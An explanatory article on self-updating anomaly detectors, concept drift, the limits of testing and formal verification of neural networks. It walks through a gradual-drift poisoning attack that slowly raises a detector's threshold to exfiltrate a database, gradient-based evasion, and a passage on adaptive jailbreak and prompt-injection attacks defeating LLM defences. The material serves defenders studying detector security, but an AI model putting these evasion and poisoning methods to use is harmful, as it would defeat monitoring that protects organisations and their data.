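# Self-adapting machine-learning systems: the limits of testing and verification, and attacks by gradual drift

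## Self-adapting detectors, testing and verification explained

A self-adapting system is a machine-learning system whose model changes during use as it learns from new data. People in computer security usually call this online learning or continual learning. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), includes any case in which data from live operation affects the model's behaviour, and warns that such cases are not always obvious.

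Cyberattack detectors are the standard example, since normal behaviour and attacks both keep changing. Many of them are anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and raise an alert when new data deviate too far. An anomaly detector needs no list of known attacks, so it can catch new ones. But as Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Antidote*, learning what is normal from training data encourages adversaries to manipulate those data.

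### A detector that retrains every night

Suppose a company with a few hundred staff runs an anomaly detector on its network. The detector reads a record of every connection, which shows which machine contacted which, at what hour, and how much data went each way. It learns what normal traffic looks like from the last thirty days of records. Every night it adds the day's traffic that raised no alert to this training data, drops the oldest day and retrains.

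The thirty days of records are the training window, the set of past data points that currently determine the model. The nightly procedure is the update rule, which stays the same while the model changes. The company also monitors the false-positive rate, the share of harmless connections that trigger an alert, because an analyst has to investigate every alert.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study one of the simplest detectors that fit this description. It represents each connection as a point in space, averages all the points in the training window, and alerts on any new point that lies further from the average than a fixed distance. Normal traffic is whatever falls inside a ball around the average. Engineers have used the method for intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and jet-engine vibration. With a kernel, a standard mathematical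 device, it can also draw boundaries with much more complicated shapes.

### Why the model has to change

Network traffic changes, so a detector whose model was never updated would soon make mistakes. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, list the usual causes of change: new services, shifting user behaviour, reconfigured infrastructure and new attacks. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also notes that data on normal network behaviour go out of date quickly.

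The general name for this is concept drift. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines it as a change in the statistical properties of the incoming data, or in the relation between those data and the label the model should give them. Researchers call a change in the data alone virtual drift and a change in the relation real drift. If the company moves its backups to a new cloud provider, the records will show large, harmless uploads to an unfamiliar address, which is virtual drift. If thieves later use the same provider to carry off stolen files, an upload that used to be safe may now be a theft, which is real drift.

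Drift also comes at different speeds. The switch of backup provider is abrupt drift. Uploads that grow month by month as a design team expands are incremental drift, a slow move from one file-sharing tool to another is gradual drift, and the rush at the end of each quarter is recurring drift. These definitions apply whether the cause is innocent or malicious. An intruder who raises the uploads from one machine a little every night also produces incremental drift, which can look much like the design team's in the connection records.

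Designers have several ways to keep a model current. Periodic retraining, as in the running example, updates the model on a schedule or when a drift alarm goes off. Retraining can start from scratch on recent data or adjust the existing parameters, and *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) describes both options for intrusion detectors. Some designs combine new data with part of the earlier training data, as *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) does for detectors in industrial control systems.

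In the extreme case, a detector updates after every data point. Kloft and Laskov show that this takes little computation for their detector, because it only has to shift an average. If the training window has a fixed size, though, each new point must replace an old one. The designer must choose whether to remove the oldest point, a random one, the one nearest to the new point, or, in effect, a copy of the average itself. This choice matters to an attacker because it helps determine how quickly honest data leave the model.

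Analysts can check only a small fraction of a day's traffic, so many systems adapt without human labels and train on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own guesses treated as if they were true. The company's detector does this too. It labels traffic as normal if it raised no alert, so every attack it misses today enters tomorrow's training window as an example of normal traffic. This can go wrong even when no attacker is trying to exploit it. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite earlier work by Kan and others in which a self-updating malware detector got worse as it retrained on its own unverified pseudo-labels.

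Updating can still be worthwhile despite these problems. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested the practice of always putting the retrained model into service. In some of their controlled set-ups, this did worse than never updating. They traced the average harm to the new model either inheriting data preparation fitted to the old model or having only a quarter as much training data. In thirteen replays of real traffic in its original order, always updating did at least as well as never updating, though they add that the replays cannot rule out such harm or establish how often it occurs. The replays also contain no attacker who watches the detector under test and adjusts to each retraining, because recorded traffic cannot react to it.

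### Testing and verification

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) distinguishes two methods the company might use to find out whether its detector works well. Testing means running the system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means producing a compelling argument, ideally a proof, that the system will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances.

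They then separate the choice of method from the choice of inputs. An engineer may care only about inputs that turn up naturally, or also about strange ones that an attacker has built on purpose. The two choices are independent, which gives four combinations:

| | Naturally occurring inputs | Inputs crafted by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Measure accuracy on a held-out set of examples | Run known attack methods and count the successes |
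| **Verification** | Statistical learning theory: a bound that the error rate is unlikely to exceed, often too loose for engineers to use | A proof that the decision stays the same everywhere in a small neighbourhood of a chosen input |

Machine-learning practice has traditionally stayed in the top left cell, but security needs the bottom right one. Testing gives a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause a failure, and security requires an upper bound. If the company's engineers run ten thousand connections through the detector and it misjudges seven, they know that at least seven inputs cause a failure, but not how many more could. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Trying known attacks helps, but a model that withstands a quick attack method may still fall to a slower, more thorough one. Kloft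 and Laskov go further and argue that no experiment can establish security, because security concerns events that could happen as well as those that happen on average.

The proofs that Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) describe each cover only a small neighbourhood around one input, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs that would need such a proof. Verification tools have developed since then. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) names formal verification and certified methods among the most promising defences against crafted inputs, though they require more computation or reduce accuracy. NIST also states that widely used learning algorithms still have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can give for some of their algorithms.

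### What the attacker knows, can do and wants

Any claim that a detector is secure rests on assumptions about the attacker. NIST sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the design of the model. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can at most send inputs and look at the responses. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Kloft and Laskov assume a white-box attacker who knows the exact state of the model at every moment. They do so partly because of Kerckhoffs's principle, the old rule in security that a defence must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Their other reason is that someone who can listen in on the network collects roughly the same harmless traffic that the detector trains on, and can build a close copy of the model. This assumption probably overstates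 what the intruder in the running example knows, since the one infected laptop carries only part of the company's traffic. It is still the right worst case to assume, because a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands weaker ones.

Kloft and Laskov borrow a distinction from file permissions and assume that the attacker can append to the training data but not overwrite it. The intruder can send new traffic from the infected laptop, and any that raises no alert will join the training window. The intruder cannot edit the stored records, delete a colleague's connections or change the model directly. The attacker may also control only a fraction of the traffic, and setting off too many false alarms would expose the attack.

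NIST lists control over training data and control over the inputs of a finished model as separate capabilities. In a self-adapting system, control over inputs can also give control over training data. Anyone who can send traffic to the company's detector today can place training data in tonight's update by keeping that traffic below the alert threshold.

Attackers also have different goals. Some want the detector to miss a particular attack, which security researchers call a violation of integrity. Others want to make the detector useless, a violation of availability. They can do this by sending junk that triggers so many false alarms that staff switch the detector off. NIST adds a third goal, stealing private information. The company's intruder wants to violate integrity, by copying the customer database to an outside server without raising an alert.

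### Evasion and poisoning

The intruder can do this by evasion or by poisoning. In evasion, they leave the model unchanged and disguise the theft. They might split the database into small pieces and send them out during office hours, so that each piece looks like an ordinary upload. Kloft and Laskov call this mimicry. In poisoning, they change the model by feeding it data, so that it later accepts an upload it would once have flagged. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, after training has finished. Neither attack is new to security software. According to NIST's taxonomy, the first poisoning attacks date from 2006, against a system that generated signatures of computer worms, and researchers have since poisoned network anomaly detectors.

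The two stages are only hours apart for the company's detector, whereas for a model that nobody updates they are months apart and often involve different people and machines. Successful evasion also causes mild poisoning by itself, because the small pieces of stolen data raised no alert and so count as normal traffic from the next morning on.

A gradual-drift attack exploits this. Suppose the infected laptop usually uploads one gigabyte a night, the detector alerts at a little over two, and the database is forty gigabytes. On the first night the intruder uploads two gigabytes of filler, which triggers no alert and enters the training window, raising the alert threshold slightly. Each night after that, the intruder uploads a little more, staying just under the current threshold, while legitimate records from earlier weeks drop out of the window. If the threshold rises far enough, the intruder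 can upload the whole database without triggering an alert. This is also called a boiling-frog attack, after the tale of the frog that stays in slowly warming water. Hoffman describes the same danger as habituating an intrusion detector to the attacker's presence. Legitimate traffic from everyone else pulls the threshold back down, so whether the attack succeeds, and after how many nights, depends on the update rule and the attacker's share of the traffic.

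### Two problems for any guarantee

If engineers test the detector thoroughly on Monday, or even prove something about it, their result applies to a model that the update rule has replaced by Tuesday morning. NCSC advises operators to treat a retrained model as a new model, since it may give quite different results, particularly on inputs near the limits of what the old one handled well. Updates may therefore need the same rigorous testing as the original release. This is manageable for a model that changes once a year, but a self-adapting model could need reassessment several times a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*.

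The other problem is that the attacker influences the next version of the detector. Repeating the whole test every morning would not protect a company from this. Test sets consist mostly of typical connections, which lie well inside the boundary, while the intruder moves the boundary only toward the forty-gigabyte upload. The detector could therefore score as well as ever on typical traffic throughout the attack, and a retest would reveal the change only if it included a similar upload.

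Hoffman therefore calls for methods to certify robustness properties that stay valid when a model changes in deployment. A proof about only one version of the model cannot provide that. The proof has to cover the update rule, which stays fixed as the model changes, and assume some limit on what the attacker can feed into it. Kloft and Laskov's analysis does this for one simple rule and one precisely described attacker, and works out how far the attacker can shift the model.

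## What testing on likely inputs can show

Suppose the company switches off the nightly retraining, so that its detector stops changing. Testing can then establish a good deal about how the detector handles ordinary traffic. Over the following week, an engineer picks 30,000 harmless connections at random, runs them through the detector and sees no false alarms. By the rule of three, a standard statistical result, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 3 divided by 30,000, or one in ten thousand.

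### Where the bound comes from

If the detector raises a false alarm on a fraction p of harmless connections, it handles one random harmless connection correctly with probability 1 − p, and n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the complement, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as the chance that a program fails at least once in n inputs. The rule of three comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p. When p is small, the solution is very nearly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A detector with a false-positive rate above 3/n therefore has less than a 5% chance of getting through n tests without a false alarm.

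The same reasoning works when some tests fail. If the detector misjudges seven out of ten thousand random connections, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about thirteen in ten thousand. Tighter bounds take more tests. On a network with a million connections a day, a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand would mean a hundred false alarms daily. To rule out more than ten a day, the engineer would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

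All of this assumes that the tests are independent. A single backup job can produce thousands of almost identical connections, and a detector that handles one correctly will handle the others correctly too. If many of the n connections in a sample are near-copies like these, the sample contains far fewer than n independent tests.

The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the detector will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make this a condition of any prediction from test data. They add that software's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert one site's figure into another's.

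The model must also stay the same, which is why nightly retraining was switched off at the start of the example. Butler and Finelli note that even more testing is needed if the failure probability varies over time, because testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

Finally, every test needs a known correct answer, which software engineers call a test oracle. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, list missing oracles among the main obstacles to testing learned systems. In the example, an analyst must confirm that each of the 30,000 connections was harmless. If the sample includes an unrecognised theft and the detector raises no alarm, the engineer will record the miss as a success.

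### An attacker does not sample at random

Machine-learning developers usually assume that the inputs a model receives in training and in use are drawn independently from the same distribution. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that this assumption leaves out anyone who deliberately picks inputs the model handles poorly.

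Suppose the company's detector passes any upload, however large, that has a certain combination of destination, hour and packet pattern. One in a billion ordinary connections has this combination. An engineer who tests a million random connections will miss the flaw with probability (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000, or about 99.9%. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million connections. This bound is correct, since the true rate is three thousand times lower. But a thief who knows the combination can use it for every upload, so the detector's failure rate on the thief's uploads is 100%.

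An attacker doesn't need a billion attempts to find a blind spot that ordinary traffic enters once in a billion inputs. Most models compute a score before they reach a decision, and the score shows whether a change to the input has brought it closer to being misjudged. A white-box attacker usually uses gradient descent. The attacker starts from a real input, calculates which small change would move the score most in the desired direction, makes that change, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times, pulling the input back whenever it strays too far from the original. Each step builds on the one before, so the length of the search depends on how the score changes with the input and hardly at all on how rarely ordinary traffic enters the blind spot. In an idealised case where each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, thirty answers are enough to single out one possibility in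 a billion.

Unless something in the model, such as its gradients, indicates where a blind spot is, a search would do no better than guessing, so how easy a blind spot is to find depends on the model. In practice, models usually contain such information. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot report that gradient-based searches reliably find inputs that ordinary models misclassify.

Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind compared random testing with two kinds of directed search on software agents that navigate mazes (*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, 2019). One search looked directly for situations in which the agent scored badly, and the other used past experience to learn which situations were likely to cause failure. Both did much better than random testing, and the researchers found in minutes failures that random testing would have taken days to reach or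 missed altogether. The agents matched human performance on average but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes, which random sampling almost never produced, and they kept failing on these mazes after the researchers removed many of the walls. Nobody had planted these failures, so such searches are useful even without an attacker.

### Average performance and the worst case

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often failures occur when inputs arrive at random from a known distribution. It does not limit which inputs can fail, or how many failing inputs exist among those that almost never arise by chance. It therefore does not contradict Goodfellow and Papernot's statement that testing can give only a lower bound.

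A random sample can be used to estimate average performance because chance alone decides which inputs go into it, so the connections that the engineer left out are, as a group, much like those tested. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than drawing them at random from ordinary traffic, so the test results put no limit on how badly the detector will handle them.

Testing with known attacks doesn't restore the bound. If the engineers try three hundred disguised thefts and the detector catches them all, they can't divide three by three hundred and claim that at most 1% of disguised thefts would succeed. That calculation requires a random sample of the thefts that future intruders will attempt, and nobody has a list of those to sample from. The next intruder may also have studied the detector and designed a theft that the engineers never tried.

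Goodfellow and Papernot accept that tests on natural inputs are enough for ordinary applications. Such tests are enough to estimate how many false alarms the company's analysts must handle each day, because that number is an average and the company's staff don't shape their traffic to raise it. Preventing the theft of the customer database is a worst-case problem, since the intruder needs to succeed only once, so it requires more than these tests.

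### Very low failure rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants found decades earlier that testing had limits, even without an attacker. Civil aviation standards require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to confirm a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years and would produce only one failure, too few for a reliable estimate.

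Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run without failure. Under their assumptions, after t hours without failure there is an even chance that the program will run for at least another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to justify even odds of another billion. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but most of the observer's confidence would then come from those beliefs.

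Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't remove this limit. Engineers find and fix the most frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six fixes and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only another long run without failure would give confidence in the fix.

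Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, confirming the same target takes about sixteen days. They doubt that many real-time control systems qualify. A detector that reads stored records can be tested quickly, but collecting enough records is difficult. Suppose the company wants to show that its detector misjudges fewer than one in a billion ordinary connections. That takes three billion tests without a failure, which a computer that checks a thousand records a second could finish in about five weeks. At a million connections a day, however, collecting the records would take more than eight years. The company would also need an analyst's verdict on every connection and a network that stayed the same throughout.

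Adding a second detector wouldn't solve the problem either, because both detectors may miss the same attacks. If each missed one attack in a million, both would miss only one in a million million, but only if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli examine this argument for programs that separate teams write to the same specification, and they reject it unless someone has shown that the failures are independent. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Learned models can also fail together. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe inputs that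 an attacker crafts to fool one model and that also fool quite different kinds of model, and even a group of models that decides by majority vote.

These results concern accidental failures, and rare faults matter much more when someone is looking for them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. An operator can tolerate a few such faults if they are triggered only by accident, but an attacker who learned how to trigger one could do so the same day.

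### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers have proposed many defences against evasion, and most published proposals include tests in which the defence does well. Other researchers have since attacked these defences again, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the early results. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting crafted inputs. A later group found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients. The group got around all seven, which hid the slope that a gradient search follows but left the misjudged inputs in place.

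*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that a proper test requires an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way by their own authors rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

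Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each an example of a different idea, and got around all of them. Under the new attacks, most of the protected models did no better than unprotected ones. The team used only well-known techniques, and its attacks were simpler than the ones the defences had survived. It sent the results to the designers of each defence. One group didn't reply, and the others all acknowledged that the attacks worked.

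The original tests had failed for fairly ordinary reasons. Some designers had reused someone else's attack, built to beat an earlier defence. Others had set their attack to maximise a quantity that was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could have missed a successful attack. One defence made the model's output change abruptly after tiny changes to the input, which left gradient descent with no useful slope to follow. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying other search methods in such cases, including ones that only send inputs and observe the scores.

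An expert can also break a defence quickly. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that an attack on a published defence took two and a half hours, from first looking at the code to the final break, and describes this as typical.

The pattern has since continued with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve defences against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, users try to get the model to produce harmful material. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the model reads. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The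 adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences let through as little as 1% of a fixed list of known attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

The designers' own tests poorly predicted what a new attacker could do, which is the important finding for the company. The success rates can't be applied to other systems, because the re-evaluations covered mostly image classifiers and language models, and the teams chose which defences to attack. Breaking thirteen out of thirteen therefore doesn't give a success rate for attacks on defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues also caution that some of the underlying techniques may still have merit, which a stronger test could reveal. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break.

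*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* names two of the few defences that have held up better. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on crafted inputs, still resists adaptive attacks. However, it takes a lot of computation for large models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack that the training left out. Certified defences come with a proof, but the proof usually covers only very small changes to an input.

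### The case for testing anyway

Attack testing is still useful. An engineer who finds a blind spot can fix it before an intruder finds it, and the maze experiments suggest that directed searches find failures much faster than random ones. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in 2017 that models were so easy to break that testing on unusual inputs was enough to expose their flaws. They expected verification to become necessary once defences improved.

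Software engineers also use a less demanding method called fuzzing, in which a program generates many random or mutated inputs and checks each one for failures. Goodfellow and Papernot point to its success in computer security as a model for machine learning. Marijan and Gotlieb describe a fuzzing tool for neural networks that did better than random testing, although they note that fuzzing is not guaranteed to meet a particular test objective. They are also wary of coverage measures, which track how much of a network the tests have activated, because testers can easily activate every unit in a network that is still vulnerable to trivial attacks.

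Real attackers also face obstacles that laboratory attackers don't. Most can reach a model only through a limited interface, and methods that need many queries are easier to notice. If each probe has a one in ten chance of catching an analyst's attention, the intruder in the running example will get through thirty probes unnoticed only about 4% of the time. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot add that disguised malware must still run and do its damage, which rules out many changes that would fool a detector. Similarly, the intruder still has to get forty gigabytes out of the building, however cleverly they disguise the uploads.

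This gives less protection when the attacker can search for weaknesses without using the live system. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe attackers who collect their own data, train a substitute model on them, search that model for weaknesses, and send only the finished input to the real target. Hoffman describes how researchers reverse-engineered a commercial antivirus product and found that it strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. Adding those strings to malware was enough to get it past the product. He also argues that attackers in this field can probe constantly and learn from each other's successes, so a defence that takes great effort to break may soon take less.

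### What a test report may claim

A good report separates ordinary performance from resistance to attack. For ordinary performance, the engineers can state which version of the model they tested, where the test connections came from, how they sampled them, and the resulting bound. In the opening example, they can claim with 95% confidence that this version raises a false alarm on fewer than one in ten thousand harmless connections, as long as traffic remains similar to that of the test week.

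For resistance to attack, the report should state what the attackers knew, which methods they used, how long they searched and how many disguised thefts got through. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. Suppose the testers try three attacks on the same hundred thefts, and each attack gets a different twenty past the detector. The detector stops 80% of thefts against any single attack, but an intruder who can choose the right attack for each theft will get sixty through. The report should give that figure.

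The final attack on the detector should come after the engineers have finished adjusting it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares this attack to a held-out test set, which loses its value once developers have tuned a model to it. If the engineers change the detector in response to the results, someone has to attack the changed version with full knowledge of the change.

If no theft gets through, the engineers can claim only that these attackers, with this knowledge and this much time, found no way past this version of the detector. Goodfellow and Papernot narrowed one of their own claims in a similar way. In 2017, when they introduced a library of standard attacks, they wrote that high accuracy against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong." In a 2018 article with McDaniel, they wrote that the same result shows only that the defence overcomes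 that standard implementation of the attack.

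## Proofs about a model and what an update does to them

A proof can rule out blind spots that testing misses, at least close to the inputs it covers. For example, if the company's detector raises an alert on a known theft, the engineers want to know whether it would still do so if an intruder disguised the theft slightly. The certified radius is the proven distance from the original input within which no disguise can change the detector's decision.

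### The certified radius of a linear detector

Suppose a simple detector describes each upload by two numbers, its volume and the unfamiliarity of its destination, on scales the engineers chose. It computes a score, w·x + b, where x holds the two numbers, w holds a weight for each, and b is a constant. A positive score triggers an alert. With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, a known theft at x = (3, 1) scores 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 8.

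An intruder who disguises this theft moves it away from (3, 1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving it a distance r lowers the score by at most r times the length of w, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. To remove all 8 points, the intruder must move the theft by at least 8/5, so the certified radius is 1.6. The proof covers every disguise within that radius, which includes infinitely many that no tester would have thought of.

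### Exact solving and bound propagation

The calculation is harder for a neural network, which passes its input through layers of small units. In the most common design, each unit, called a ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the input changes, some units switch on or off, so the score no longer changes at a steady rate.

If each unit is fixed as on or off, however, the rest of the network is linear, and a standard solver can check it exactly. Reluplex, a verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, uses this property. Goodfellow and Papernot note that it could handle much larger networks than the earliest verification system, which had been demonstrated only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units.

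ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is a well-known set of test cases from that period. Each network has five inputs and 300 units that can be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. A solver has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

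Bound propagation is faster but less precise. The verifier starts with the range of values each input feature can take, computes the range each unit can produce, and continues layer by layer until it has a range for the score. If the whole range is positive, every input in the set triggers an alert.

A tiny network shows how bound propagation works and where it loses precision. Its single input x lies between −1 and 1. One hidden unit outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The score is 1.5 minus both outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so bound propagation gives a lowest possible score of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the score is always positive. The true minimum is 0.5, because at most one output is above zero for any x. Bound propagation gives a lower figure because it allows both outputs to equal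 1 at once.

The verifier can recover the lost precision by splitting the problem. If x is zero or more, the second unit is off, and if x is negative, the first unit is off. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so it is always positive and the proof is complete. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample, a real input in the set that gets the wrong decision. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier always reaches one of these two results. The best current tools replace the plain ranges with linear bounds, which keep some of the information about how units depend on each other.

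### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on takes place every year and runs all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 round had thirteen tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total.

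The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The aircraft networks once took days to check. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of these problems, and the fastest tools solved many of them in under three seconds.

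The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all eighteen of its properties. Another set, closer to the company's needs, contained 150 problems on three malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 150, 29 of them with a counterexample. A deliberately basic tool settled 149, so size alone is no longer an obstacle to verifying a malware classifier.

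Some much smaller networks are still hard to verify. One of the competition's problem sets comes from six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran 10,000 checks on each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the architecture, the training and the amount of change the proof must allow for.

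Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once, and the worst tool did so 955 times. The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no such check for a proof, so they accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

This matters for one set of 200 problems on vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image classifier. The tool that came tenth overall claimed to prove all 200, while the winner proved only 123. The tenth-placed tool may have a better method for these networks. But the proposers of this set had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require tools to output proofs as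 research on generating them grows. A company that relies on verification today would be wise to run at least two independent tools.

### Inputs and disguises outside the proof

Even a correct certificate for the theft at (3, 1) doesn't cover a theft at (0, 2), which has its own score and radius. The engineers can't list every future theft in advance.

The radius also depends on how the engineers measure distance. The figure of 1.6 uses ordinary straight-line distance. If the intruder can change each of the two numbers by up to the same amount, the radius is 8/(3 + 4), or about 1.14. If the limit applies to the total size of the two changes, the radius is 8/4 = 2. All three figures are correct for the same detector and theft, and the right one to use depends on what an intruder can do.

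Goodfellow and Papernot point out that researchers choose small, regular neighbourhoods mainly because people agree that everything inside them deserves the same label. The full set of inputs that deserve this label is probably larger and less regular. An intruder who splits one upload into forty, or waits until office hours, changes the connection records a great deal but commits the same theft. A proof about tiny changes to each number in those records would not cover either tactic.

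Some of the competition's problem sets use neighbourhoods that are closer to real changes. One covers the images a camera would record if it moved slightly. Another covers rewordings of a sentence. Its makers generate many rewordings, convert each into a list of numbers, and ask for a proof over the smallest box that contains them all. On this set, the leading tools found counterexamples to 662 of 1,080 properties. A proof over this box is more relevant to what an attacker could do, but the box may still miss rewordings that the generator never produced.

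### What one update does to a certificate

A certificate also applies to only one set of weights. Suppose the linear detector retrains overnight on traffic that includes many harmless-looking uploads to unfamiliar addresses. Retraining lowers the weight on unfamiliar destinations and raises the alert threshold, giving w = (3, 3) and b = −8. The theft at (3, 1) still triggers an alert, but its score has fallen to 9 + 3 − 8 = 4. The length of w is now √18, or about 4.24, so the certified radius is 4/4.24, or about 0.94.

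The old certificate, with its radius of 1.6, is now false. An intruder who moves the theft to (2.3, 0.3), a distance of about 0.99, gets a score of −0.2 and no alert. The same disguised theft scored 3.1 the day before. An ordinary regression test could easily miss the change, because the original theft still triggers an alert.

The engineers can keep a weaker guarantee if they limit the update in advance. Suppose they let w move a distance of at most 1 and b change by at most 3. The theft at (3, 1) lies √10, or just under 3.17, from the origin, so the change in w can lower its score by less than 3.17 and the change in b by at most 3. The score therefore stays above 8 − 3.17 − 3 = 1.83. The new w has length at most 5 + 1 = 6, so the radius stays above 1.83/6, or about 0.30. This guarantee holds for every update within the limits, whatever data produced it.

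The guaranteed radius is well below the 0.94 that remained after the update above, even though that update reached both limits. It is also slightly below the radius of about 0.43 left by the worst update the limits allow, because the calculation assumes that w loses as much score as possible and also grows as long as possible, and no single update can do both.

However, the changes allowed each night add up. After two nights at the full limits, w could have moved by 2 and b by 6, and the detector might no longer raise an alert on the theft. Smaller steps only delay this. If w can move by 0.1 a night and b by 0.3, the guaranteed score falls by about 0.62 a night and reaches zero on the thirteenth night. A gradual-drift attack can exploit these small permitted changes. To keep the guarantee indefinitely, the engineers would have to limit the model's total distance from a frozen reference model,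 an earlier copy that they have checked and no longer update.

### Verifying again and reusing old proofs

The most direct remedy is to repeat the whole proof after each update and put the new model into service only if it passes. This gives the new model as strong a guarantee as the old one had, but the time it takes depends heavily on the model. The 150 malware problems in the competition had a total time limit of 4.2 hours, so a company with a similar classifier and a similar number of reference inputs could check each new version overnight. For the hardest of the six image classifiers, 1,433 of the 10,000 checks ran out of time. Those checks alone would keep one machine busy for more than sixteen days without producing an answer. If a detector updates every few minutes, even a fast verifier would not finish before the next update.

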